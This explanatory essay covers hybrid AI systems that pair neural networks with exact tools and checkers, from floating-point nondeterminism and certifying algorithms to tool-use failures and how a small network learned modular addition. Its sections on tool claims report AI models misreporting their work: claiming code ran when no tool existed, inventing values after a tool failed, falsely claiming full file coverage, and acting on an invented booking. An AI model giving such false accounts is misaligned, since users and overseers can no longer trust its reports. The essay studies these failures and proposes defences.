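# Exact and latent computation in hybrid AI systems: the boundary between them and the risks of crossing it

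## Exact and latent computation, and what a check can prove

A hybrid AI system combines exact and latent computation. Exact computation applies stated rules to symbols or numbers and gives precisely the result those rules define, as when a program does long division, answers a database query or tests a step of a formal proof. Latent computation happens inside a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit many examples. Nobody writes down the rules the network should follow to get from input to output, so nobody can check its steps against them.

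Hybrid systems include chatbots that hand sums to a calculator, programs that turn an English question into logic for a solver, and language models that write mathematical proofs for a small program to check. The usual argument for building them is that the learned part handles language, pictures and guesswork while the exact part provides reliability. How much of that reliability carries over to the final answer depends on where each part sits in the system and on exactly what has been checked.

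Whether a computation counts as exact or latent depends on the task under discussion. A neural network runs on ordinary hardware, and every multiplication in it follows published rules down to the last bit. But no published rule defines which billions of multiplications amount to a correct translation of a sentence into French.

### Exact, deterministic and checkable

Exactness, determinism and checkability are distinct properties, and a system can easily have one without another, but discussions of reliable AI tend to conflate them. A computation is exact when it gives the result that the rules define. It is deterministic when the same input always produces the same output. An answer is checkable when a separate procedure can determine whether it is right, preferably with far less work than it took to find the answer.

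A check proves an answer correct only for the question it tests, so a slightly different question needs a different check. Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,633. The answer 89 × 97 might come from a textbook method, a neural network or a lucky guess, and one multiplication verifies it in every case. If they ask for prime factors instead, the check must also confirm that 89 and 97 are prime. It is enough to confirm that none of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides either number, because every composite number below 121 is divisible by at least one of those four.

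Suppose a network that runs with no randomness is asked to factor 8,633 and answers 87 × 99. That product is 8,613, so the answer is wrong, and the network will give the same wrong answer on every run. Repeatability is useful for finding faults but is not evidence of correctness. Correct answers can also vary between runs. A search program that starts from random points may report the factor 89 on one run and 97 on another, and both are right.

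A user may also be unable to check the result of an exact computation. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of deciding whether the points of a graph (a diagram of points joined by lines) can be split into two groups so that every line runs from one group to the other. A conventional program prints only yes or no, so even if the program is flawless, the user can't tell from its output. A certifying algorithm also prints a witness, which the user can check. If the answer is yes, the witness is the grouping. If the answer is no, it is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. The groups must alternate around the loop, so an odd loop returns to its starting point in the wrong group. The user needs to understand why such a loop rules out a grouping, but not why every ungroupable graph contains one.

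McConnell and colleagues had buggy software in mind and do not discuss language models, but their argument still applies because it does not depend on what produced the answer. They knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, and they hold that only such algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks. They also concede that many problems still have no known suitable witness.

### Tokens, layers and rounding

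Most of the networks in the following cases are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a token's vector, combines it with information from earlier tokens, and adds the result back to the vector. This running vector, called the residual stream, carries each layer's results to later layers. The weights determine what each layer adds, and they stay fixed while the model is in use.

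After the last layer, the network produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The pick is usually partly random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. At "temperature zero", the software always picks the token with the top score, which engineers call greedy decoding. Even without this randomness, the same prompt often doesn't produce the same text every time, because of rounding.

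Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The format bfloat16, common in AI, keeps eight significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 256 but only the even ones between 256 and 512. The true sum of 256 and 1, 257, is halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, whereas 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. Both calculations follow the format's rules, but their results differ because the additions were done in a different order.

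A transformer layer adds up thousands of products for every number it computes. Outputs vary because a server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects how the chip divides up these additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from an AI company, gives evidence against the common explanation that parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. In its test, the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on one graphics chip, returned identical bits every time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also attributes the variation to arithmetic rather than chance. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last bit can swap their order, and the text continues from a different word.

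The choice of number format has a similar effect. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran one model on the same prompts and hardware in two 16-bit formats and got different outputs. Whether the chosen token changed at a given step depended mainly on how close the top two scores were. The error accumulated over 22 layers did not distinguish the steps where the token changed from those where it did not.

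Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the system somewhat and is harder than one might expect. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested two programs for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang, in the modes meant to give repeatable output. They compared the raw scores bit by bit while varying how the server handled each request. Three of four configurations passed every test on Llama3.1-8B, but all four showed mismatches in every category of test on Gemma3-4B. A mismatch in the scores need not change the chosen token. Their own engine, Vosti, matched on all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they provide machine-checked proofs that a request's output does not depend on the other traffic.

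Qin and colleagues state explicitly that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce scores that differ from what the model should compute. Even a model that computes its scores perfectly can answer 87 × 99 incorrectly.

### The boundary and its two crossings

The boundary in a hybrid system is where results pass between exact and latent computation. A crossing is learned-to-exact when an exact procedure takes a network's output as input, and exact-to-learned when a network takes an exact result as input.

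A user asks a chatbot whether 8,633 chairs can be arranged in a full rectangle with more than one row. The model sends a program a request to factor 8,633, which is a learned-to-exact crossing. The program returns 89 and 97, and the model tells the user that 89 rows of 97 will work, which is an exact-to-learned crossing. If the model gets one digit wrong in the request and asks for the factors of 8,663, the program correctly reports that the number is prime, and the model tells the user that no such rectangle is possible. If the model instead gets a digit wrong when reporting the result, it might tell the user that 98 rows of 97 will work. The program works correctly in both cases, so testing it more thoroughly would not prevent either error.

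*Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc* (Bembenek, 2025), a position paper, describes systems in which language-model calls and symbolic procedures run in sequence, and each piece of data belongs wholly to one side or the other. Bembenek observes that data is reinterpreted whenever it crosses from one side to the other. A symbol with a fixed definition in a logic program reaches the language model as text, and nothing guarantees that the model will interpret it according to that definition. The model's conclusions may therefore be inconsistent with the program's logic.

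His other complaint is about the guess-and-check loop, a very common arrangement in which a language model proposes a solution, an exact procedure tests it, and if the test fails, the model receives the reason and tries again. Classical reasoning software has similar loops, but the guesses come from programs that respect what earlier failures have ruled out. For example, a puzzle with three switches has eight possible settings. A conventional search strikes out each setting that fails, so after at most eight tries it has either a solution or a proof that there is none. A language model can be told that on-off-on fails and propose on-off-on again. Bembenek notes that the loop may therefore make no progress even when the number of possible solutions is finite, and that there is no limit on the number of calls to the model.

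He proposes reversing this arrangement. An ordinary search procedure takes every step, and the language model's output only guides which branch it tries first, so bad guidance slows the search but doesn't stop it. The evidence for this design is still limited to a proof-of-concept test with ChatGPT on one kind of program analysis. The criticism of the loop does not depend on this design, but it concerns only what such loops can guarantee, not how often they succeed in practice.

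### What a chain of parts inherits

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for deciding what kind of trust each output deserves when a system runs exact and learned parts in sequence. A computed quantity inherits the limits of every fitted part on its inference path, meaning every part with parameters estimated from data that the system uses to produce that quantity. Fitted parts elsewhere in the system do not affect it.

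One of their experiments illustrates the rule. The quantity to learn depended only on the distance from a central point. They built a network that computes this distance exactly, discards the direction, and fits the rest from data. Its error stayed at about 0.05 in directions absent from the training data. At distances absent from the training data, its error rose to 4.88, twice that of an ordinary network without the built-in geometry. Anyone could have predicted from the design that the network would be dependable in new directions and poor at new distances.

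A broader criterion underlies the rule. According to Rocha and colleagues, a system gives right answers outside the range of its training data only if the computation it executes has the same structure as the process that generated the data, which guarantees that the two agree on every admissible input. A piecewise-linear network, a common type, can fit x² very accurately between −3 and 3, but beyond 3 it continues in a straight line, roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 it returns about 27, whereas the formula x · x gives the correct value, 36, and works for every other x too. The same type of network can learn the absolute value of x and extend it correctly without limit, because that function, like the network, is made of straight pieces.

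Under this criterion, exactness also doesn't depend on whether the answer is a plain yes or no. A network's output is still a fitted guess after it is rounded to yes or no, while a program that correctly computes a probability of 0.37 from given probabilities is exact.

The field has not agreed on this proposal. Rocha and colleagues say that the criterion is not a theorem, and they name findings that would refute it, such as a fitted system that stays in exact agreement even on inputs chosen to make it fail. In *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), György, Lattimore and two colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, share part of the diagnosis. Conventional training aims at a good average over some range of inputs, which does not imply a right answer on each one. But they argue that learning systems could aim at correctness on every input and reach it, which leaves more room for learned exactness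 than Rocha and colleagues expect of current networks. The rule about paths holds whichever side is right. If a fitted part turns out to be perfect, the output has no limits to inherit from it, but until someone has shown that, the path still has to be checked.

A second rule is that an exact module adds no error of its own but can enlarge the error it receives. For example, a network might read x from a photograph of a dial and pass it to a module that computes 1/(x − 1). If the true value is 1.05 and the network reads 1.10, the input is off by less than five per cent. The module then returns 10 instead of 20, so the output is off by half even though the division was correct.

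Sheneman (2026) states both halves of this formally in *The Neural Compiler*. His software turns known formulas into fixed modules inside a trainable network. Each module matches its formula, up to floating-point rounding, on what he calls its safe domain, the inputs for which no step divides by zero or takes the square root of a negative number or the logarithm of a non-positive one. For the formula above, the safe domain excludes x = 1. He tested whether the network could recover unknown constants in fifteen physics equations whose form was known. It recovered them to within one per cent in thirteen. In the other two, the formula was just as exact, but training failed to find the constants, and in one of them the estimate was off by more than 95 per cent.

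The growth of errors along a chain has a simple ceiling, which Sheneman and Rocha and colleagues both give. Let ε be the most that a stage can be wrong by on its own, and let L be the largest factor by which a stage can stretch a difference between two inputs. For three stages the total error is at most

ε₁L₂L₃ + ε₂L₃ + ε₃.

Each stage's error can grow in every stage after it. If every ε is zero, the total error is zero however much the stages stretch differences, so exact modules can form chains of any length. With twenty fitted stages that are each wrong by up to 0.0001, the ceiling is 0.002 if no stage stretches differences and about 105 if each stage can double them. These are worst cases, and a stage with L below 1 shrinks the errors that reach it. The formula 1/(x − 1) has no finite L near x = 1, so the ceiling does not limit the error there.

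Many hybrids handle sentences and formulas, where an answer is simply right or wrong and a probability says more than a distance. Consider a system that answers questions in three steps. A language model translates the question into logic and gets it right 95 per cent of the time. An exact solver solves what it receives, always correctly. The model then reads the solver's result and reports it correctly 98 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the whole is right in 0.95 × 1 × 0.98 = 0.931 of cases, or about 93 per cent. (Should the errors tend to fall on the same questions, the figure could be as high as 95 per cent. It cannot fall below 93, whatever the dependence.)

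Out of a thousand questions, then, 50 go wrong in translation and 19 of the remaining 950 go wrong in the reading, so 69 users get a wrong answer. The solver was correct every time, so a check on its work would pass all thousand and catch none of the 69. To catch the 50, a check must compare the logic with the user's original question, which exists only in ordinary language.

### What a checker's yes and no are worth

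A network can also be used where its mistakes don't make the result wrong. Rocha and colleagues point out that a network is not on the inference path of the output if it only suggests candidates for something else to test and execute. In the factoring example, the network only proposes 89 and 97, and multiplying them determines whether they are correct.

A checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. It is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer to the question it was given. A second language model that grades the first one's work is also a checker, but nobody can show that it is sound. A small exact checker is appealing because there is little to examine. *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, a plain-language account of certificates from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, explains that only the checker needs careful scrutiny, however complicated the program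 that found the answer is.

A guarantee depends on a little more than the checker. It holds only if everything in the trusted base works correctly: the checker, the compiler that translated it into machine code, the hardware, and the stated assumptions. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes an attempt to make the software part of that base as small as possible, for a system that runs a program only after checking a proof of its safety. That part consists of a logical definition of "safe" and a short C program. The designers avoided software libraries, which would have enlarged the base, and kept the checker small enough for a person to examine in machine language. Even careful work can leave much to trust. Vosti's proofs cover the engine and the source code of its calculations on the graphics chip, but they assume that the compiler translates this source code correctly into what the chip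 runs.

When a guess-and-check loop has a sound checker, a yes is guaranteed to be correct, but a no may only mean that the search ended too early. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) proves this in general form. In its loop, a proposer generates candidates by any computable method, a checker accepts or rejects each one in finite time, and the loop answers no if it exhausts its budget. A yes is correct because a candidate has passed the check, even if the proposer is only a list of random strings. A better proposer finds more answers within the same budget, but it doesn't make any individual yes more certain.

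When the loop returns no, it means only that the candidates ran out. Kang and Kim show that there is a limit to how far this can be improved for undecidable families of problems, where no program can correctly sort every case into those that have an answer and those that don't. One example is whether a mathematical statement has a proof. For these families, every loop with a budget returns no on infinitely many problems that do have an answer. If it were wrong on only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would give a program that sorts every case correctly, which is impossible.

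Even when a checker accepts a proof, the result depends on assumptions that the proof does not establish, and Kang and Kim list them. The checker must be sound. The theory used in the proof must be consistent, since any statement can be proved in a contradictory theory. The definitions must mean what the reader takes them to mean. If the proof concerns the safety of a machine, the mathematical model must also match the machine that is actually running.

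A negative answer can be trusted when it rests on a complete search or comes with evidence that can be checked. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so testing whether 8,633 is prime requires trying only the 24 primes below 93. The first 23 do not divide it, but the last, 89, does. A search that stopped one step early would have found no factor, but it would not have shown that 8,633 is prime. For 8,663, none of the same 24 primes is a divisor, which proves that it is prime because the list is known to be complete. Evidence can also prove a negative answer, as when an odd loop shows that a graph does not split into two groups. Finding the loop gives a yes to another question, whether the graph contains an odd loop, and a sound checker can confirm that yes like any other.

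## A language model that uses a calculator or runs code

The simplest hybrid in wide use is a language model connected to a calculator or an interpreter (a program that runs code). The system does arithmetic as reliably as any computer. Most of its mistakes are in what the model writes before and after the calculation.

The method dates from late 2022, when two research groups had language models write short programs for an interpreter to run. One group called this "program-aided language models" and the other called it "program of thoughts". In early 2023, Meta trained Toolformer to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into its own text. Many newer models learn when to call a tool through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

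### One multiplication, step by step

Suppose a user asks for 4,387 × 6,219. The model can calculate the answer directly with its weights, or write `4387*6219` in a format that marks a tool call. The software around the model, often called the harness, then stops the text generation, passes the expression to an interpreter and appends the result, 27282753. The model runs again on the longer text and answers the user. In harder problems this cycle repeats, and each round adds reasoning, code and the code's output to the model's input.

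The harness detects the call, the interpreter multiplies, and the harness inserts the result. These steps are exact, and Python handles whole numbers of any length without rounding. The model uses latent computation to decide whether to make the call, choose the expression, read the result and word the answer, and it can fail at any of these steps.

Whether a model calls a tool often has little to do with whether the tool would help. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compared models' answers with and without a calculator. GPT-5.5 rarely reported needing the calculator, and it sometimes made a call after reporting no need. On a set of word problems with large numbers, Llama3.2-IT got 10 problems right only with the calculator and 219 only without it. The wording of the prompt also affects whether a model calls the tool. In a calculator experiment in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*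 (2026), a Gemma-3 model never called the tool under the prompt that worked for Qwen3 models, so the experimenters had to write another.

If the model swaps two digits and writes `4387*6291`, the interpreter returns 27,598,617, the correct product of the wrong numbers. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested the effect of such errors. Models answered questions using simulated weather, calendar and medical tools, and software changed one detail of the first call after the model had written it, for example from London to Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, each pair with the same model and task, the error rate was 52.4 per cent without the change and 74.5 per cent with it. Of the 516 tasks that the models got right without the change, they got 286 wrong with it. In 157 of those, the model never repeated the call with the right detail, although the tool's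 reply was about the wrong city or patient. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may notice more of these errors.

The last steps require the model to copy what it reads. This is easy for eight digits but not for long results. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested models on copying lists of high-precision numbers into Python code. Some models reliably copied 100 numbers, but none produced a perfect copy of 300 or 500.

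### When a calculator lowers accuracy

A model that can already do the arithmetic may do worse with a calculator. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three models school word problems padded with related but useless text. They added the parts of tool use one at a time. In one condition, the models had to use the format of tool calls but had no tool. In another, they could make calls but got back only a placeholder. The researchers also rigged a calculator to return the correct final answer whatever the model asked it to compute. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

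| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning, no tool | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Tool-call format, no tool | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Calls allowed, placeholder returned | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Calculator rigged to return the final answer | 89.2 | 93.4 | 82.2 |

The models' accuracy was between 14 and 33 percentage points lower with a working calculator than with ordinary reasoning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the protocol of making calls and handling replies, because accuracy falls furthest when the models start making calls. The placeholder condition probably overstates the protocol's effect, since the model must also cope with a tool that returns nothing useful. This does not affect the overall loss, which was measured with a working calculator.

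The calculator added little here. Of the problems that a model solved with the working calculator but not with the placeholder, it also solved 90 to 95 per cent by ordinary reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence about calculations that a model cannot do unaided. On questions that required looking up several facts, tools lowered scores by at most 2.5 points.

The rigged calculator nearly isolates the reading step. GPT-4.1-mini still missed 18 per cent of the problems. In between two-thirds and three-quarters of the two Qwen models' remaining failures, the tool's last output was correct but the model's answer was wrong.

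### When the model and the tool disagree

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, examined what happens when a model's reasoning contradicts the output of its own code. They used a language model to audit more than 32,000 mathematics solutions from open models trained to write Python as they reason. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the wrong solutions contained such a contradiction, and in over half of the conflicts the model kept its own conclusion. Xu and colleagues call an error "Tool Ignored" when the tool's output was correct but the model still gave a wrong answer. These cases made up at least 15 per cent of errors for each of four models on each of four datasets.

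One problem asked for the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The squared distance is x² + (x²/2 − 9)², which has its minimum of 17 at x² = 16. The code returned 17, but the model had reasoned to 18 and gave that as its answer. (The value 18 is the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the horizontal axis.) The request and the calculation were both correct, so the failure occurred entirely in the exact-to-learned crossing. Prompts may contribute to such failures. The prompt for SimpleTIR, one of the model families in the study, includes a statement that the model can choose not to believe the result.

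Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, found the opposite tendency. They asked open models 542 factual questions without a tool, and then again with a tool result that the researchers had set to be right or wrong. Because they knew whether each source was correct, they could tell useful reliance on the tool from harmful reliance. Four models trained to follow instructions, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, behaved much alike:

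- When the model's own answer was right and the tool was wrong, the model kept its answer in only 6.5 to 17.1 per cent of cases.
- When the model was wrong and the tool was right, it adopted the tool's answer in 86.0 to 93.1 per cent.
- When both were wrong, it repeated the tool's wrong answer in 78.4 to 86.0 per cent, although it should have pointed out the conflict and declined to answer.

Two annotators read 120 responses that adopted a wrong result and found no mention of any disagreement in them. A model with 70 billion weights kept its correct answers more often, but only 21 per cent of the time.

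The two studies are compatible. Xu and colleagues report shares of wrong answers, and a model that follows its tool nine times out of ten can still make many of its errors in the remaining cases. The models also had different information to compare with the tool's output, a derivation they had just written out in the mathematics problems but only a remembered fact in MemToC. How the information is labeled can also matter. When Varlamov and colleagues presented the same wrong values as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, Qwen2.5-7B adopted them 35 percentage points less often, though three of the five models showed no such effect.

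More recent models also accept wrong results. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) corrupted one tool result per problem on a set of 31 mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 100 to 72.4 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 100 to 81.5 per cent.

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, corrupted about one in seven calculator calls while models solved school word problems. In one run the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6 without repeating the call or mentioning the error. In a pilot, it solved 28 of 30 problems but repeated a calculation in only two of them. An evaluator who looked only at final answers would not learn that the calculator was faulty. The researchers also set a chemistry task that depended on stored molecular energies, which a model cannot work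 out for itself. None of the five open models they tested on it re-checked the calculator.

Models thus seem best at rejecting a wrong result when they could have solved the problem without the tool. For 4,387 × 6,219, a result ending in 4 must be wrong, because 7 × 9 ends in 3. A result of 2.7 million must also be wrong, because 4,000 × 6,000 is 24 million. But 27,228,753, which is the correct product with two digits swapped, passes both tests, and rejecting it takes nearly the full multiplication.

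### Why a fixed rule fails

Always accepting the tool's result fails when the tool is broken or the request was wrong. In the case of `4387*6291`, accepting the result gives the user the wrong product.

A model that keeps its own answer whenever it is confident can do worse than one that always follows its tool. Suppose the model and the tool disagree on 100 questions, and the tool is right on 80 of them and the model on the other 20. Suppose also that the model is confident on 40 of these questions and right on 15 of them, but right on only 5 of the other 60. The model is right more often when it is confident. But if it keeps its own answer on the 40 and follows the tool on the 60, it gets 15 + 55 = 70 right, while always following the tool gets 80. Keeping confident answers works better only if the model is right in more than half of the disputes where it is confident.

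Xu and colleagues propose a trust calibration that scores the model's confidence in its code instead of its answer. At each token of the code, the harness takes the highest probability the model assigned to any candidate. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which for n numbers is the nth root of their product. If the score is at least 0.96, the harness inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserts one telling the model to reconsider its code or reasoning. Across eight models, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points.

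Scoring the code is sensible because the interpreter's output depends on it. But a model can assign high probability to wrong code, and averaging across tokens can hide one doubtful digit. If 99 tokens in a 100-token program have probability 1 and one has 0.5, the score (the geometric mean) is 0.5^(1/100), or about 0.993, which passes easily. The same doubtful token in a ten-token expression gives a score of 0.933, which triggers a second check.

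Varlamov and colleagues tested whether prompts or further training would help. When asked to assess which source was more likely to be correct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept its correct answers 32 points more often but followed correct tools 9 points less often. It also declined to answer after a tool error 54 points less often. Training on examples of well-resolved conflicts made gemma-2-9b keep correct answers 17.0 points more often and follow correct tools 5.6 points more often. The same training made Mistral-7B keep correct answers 41.8 points more often but follow correct tools 27.6 points less often. A test that used only wrong tool results would have shown Mistral-7B's large gain but not its loss.

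Another fix is to make the model check every answer. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi had the harness intercept the first answer and prompt the model to review its reasoning and tool use before resubmitting. Both Claude models then solved every corrupted problem. When checking was optional, accuracy stayed between 79 and 85 per cent, and the models called the available verifier in only 26 of 109 corrupted runs. The perfect score probably overstates how well the method works. Only one call per problem was corrupted, so the model could get the right value by repeating the call, which it did in 11 of 55 runs. The problems were also easy enough to solve without a tool.

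### Copying the result by program

Software can copy the result into the answer so the model can't misread it. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* does this in its calculator experiment, although the experiment's purpose is to study training methods. A model that chooses the calculator only has to write an expression, and the software uses the result as the answer. If the answer should be a full sentence, the model could write "The product is" and a placeholder for a program to fill in.

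This arrangement guarantees that the user sees the number the calculator returned. The expression can still be wrong, and the arrangement does not help when the model must reason further from the result. For example, if the user wants to know whether the product exceeds 27 million, either the code must make the comparison or the model must read the number.

A weaker version lets the model do the copying and then compares its answer with the tool's output. This works well when the answer is a single number but is harder in free text. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number absent from the tool results. On GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 62 answers. Without the monitor, the model had got only 24 per cent of those tasks wrong, which was below its average error rate. List numbering and parts of dates had also triggered the rule.

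### Claims about tools that never ran

A model can output a supposed tool result when no tool has run. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often produced false claims of having run Python code, which it had no tool to do. Some conversations included a claim that it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT.

Gurram measured how often 13 models did this with his simulated tools, and traced most cases to the harness. The rate ranged from zero to 42.5 per cent of runs. These are lower bounds, since his detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged. The commercial models made no tool call in 469 runs. In 462 of these, the model had written both a request and a final answer in one stretch of text. The harness checked for a final answer first, found one and ended the run before executing the request, so the answer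 contained the result the model had predicted. The exact side was at fault here, because the program correctly followed a badly chosen rule. If the harness had stopped the text at the end of each request, the tool would have run before the model could answer. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61 per cent of runs in this harness and in 93.5 per cent with a standard tool-calling interface.

Models also invent values when a tool call runs but returns nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash by having it look up fictional records, such as a bank balance, with tools that always failed. The model never misreported what had happened when the tool returned an error status, but it often did when the status was "ok" and the value was missing or garbled. It invented a figure, passed on the garbled text as the answer or gave a false reason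 for declining. It did so in up to 45.3 per cent of cases where the tool had blanked out the value, and in 14.1 per cent of cases over all types of failure. Adding one sentence that required the model to declare the retrieval OK or FAILED before answering cut the overall rate to 0.87 per cent. Much of the problem would disappear if tools reported their failures properly.

False reports persist in much stronger models on longer tasks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing collections of files and compared each final report with the record of what the model had opened. In 67.9 per cent of runs the model missed at least one file, even though reading a single distinctive line of a file counted as covering it. In 53 per cent of these incomplete runs the model explicitly claimed full coverage,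 and in another 27 per cent it did not disclose the gap. Claude Fable 5 covered every file in 47 of 100 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 39. Models that made false claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that covered every file.

A model can also use a false claim as the input to a real action. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a travel-booking task in which the model reported a payment and a reservation that appeared in no tool output. It then created real calendar events from the invented details. The calendar software worked correctly, and the entries would have looked like any others to anyone who later checked the calendar.

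### Comparing a claim with the record

The remedy for invented tool calls is to keep the record of calls where the model cannot write to it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a receipt for every call. The software that runs the tool stores the tool's name, the time, and short fingerprints of the input and output, and signs them with a secret key that the model never receives. If the model cites a receipt that does not exist, a lookup will show that it is missing. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) goes further and labels information by its origin, such as a user's statement or a verified tool result, and its public interface offers no way to sign the model's own prose.

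This check depends on trusting the software that runs the tools, the secret key and the stored log. An unsigned log is often enough. Gurram found false claims without using signatures, as did Smyth and colleagues. A signature helps when something other than the trusted software might alter the record.

Comparing the record with free text reintroduces a latent step. Smyth and colleagues computed exactly which files a model had opened, but used another language model to judge what each report claimed. A system can avoid the latent step by requiring claims in a fixed form, such as a receipt number beside every calculated figure.

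A receipt shows that a call ran and what it returned, but not that it was the right call. If the user types 4,387 and 6,219 and asks for their product, but the model sends `4387*6291`, the receipt is still valid. In this case, a program can find the swapped digits by comparing the expression with the question. But if the user describes a delivery of 4,387 crates with 6,219 bolts in each and asks how many bolts remain after some returns, no such simple comparison can confirm that the expression fits the question.

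## Arithmetic that a network learns for itself

When a language model answers an arithmetic question without a tool call, it calculates the answer with its weights, so there is no interpreter to rely on and no record to check it against. Researchers have still worked out how networks do a few such calculations. The clearest case is a small network that learned to add using a kind of trigonometry.

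### Addition on a dial

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means that counting starts again at 0 after 112, as on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon answered all of those correctly but got most of the others wrong. Its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100 per cent only after around 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump known as grokking. Memorized answers do not help with unseen questions, so the network had to contain a method, which Nanda and colleagues recovered from the weights.

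The network's representation of a number can be pictured as a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks and one hand. On a dial of frequency k, the hand moves forward k marks each time the number increases by 1, so the number a puts the hand at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network stores a vector for each of its 113 numbers, and the vector for a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of the hand's tip.

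The next step adds the two angles. The network multiplies the stored coordinates and combines the products according to two school identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This gives the position of the hand after it has turned by a and then by b. A full turn brings the hand back to where it was, so the network never has to subtract 113.

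Finally, the network scores every possible answer c from 0 to 112. The score is

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

which amounts to turning the hand back by c and measuring how close it comes to zero. The right answer brings it back exactly, and the cosine is then 1, the highest value it can have. Every other answer leaves the hand somewhere else and scores less.

With a single dial, the correct answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. For 100 + 50, the correct answer is 37, and the wrong answer 45 is too high by 8. On the dial of frequency 14, that error moves the hand 8 × 14 = 112 marks, one short of a full turn, so 45 scores 0.998 against 1 for 37. On the dial of frequency 35, the same error moves the hand 280 marks, which is two full turns plus 54 marks, almost to the opposite side of the dial, so 45 scores −0.99. The network adds up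 the scores from five dials, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5, 45 scores about 1.4, and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. Nanda and colleagues found that removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies improved it slightly. When they replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the test loss (a measure of error that also accounts for the network's confidence) fell to about a fifth of its former value. The formula therefore performs better than the network it describes, and what it leaves out is mostly noise.

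### Approximate inside, right outside

The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector separately, using hundreds or thousands of simple units called neurons. Nanda and colleagues knew what went into the network's MLP and what came out, but they did not explain how its neurons produced the result. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for a variant that adds modulo 59.

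This variant uses a method that earlier researchers named "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" above. It averages the positions of the two hands, which gives a point in the direction halfway between them. The MLP then doubles the angle. If the hands point in opposite directions, their average is zero and that dial gives no information. The network makes up for this with extra dials at twice the main frequencies.

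Yip and colleagues found that the MLP doubles the angle by estimating an area. With φ running once around the circle,

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and k now stands for the whole angle per unit. The right-hand side is the score from before, apart from the factor of ⅔. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under the curve on the left, and the sum of the rectangles comes close to the true area. A finite number of rectangles rarely matches it perfectly.

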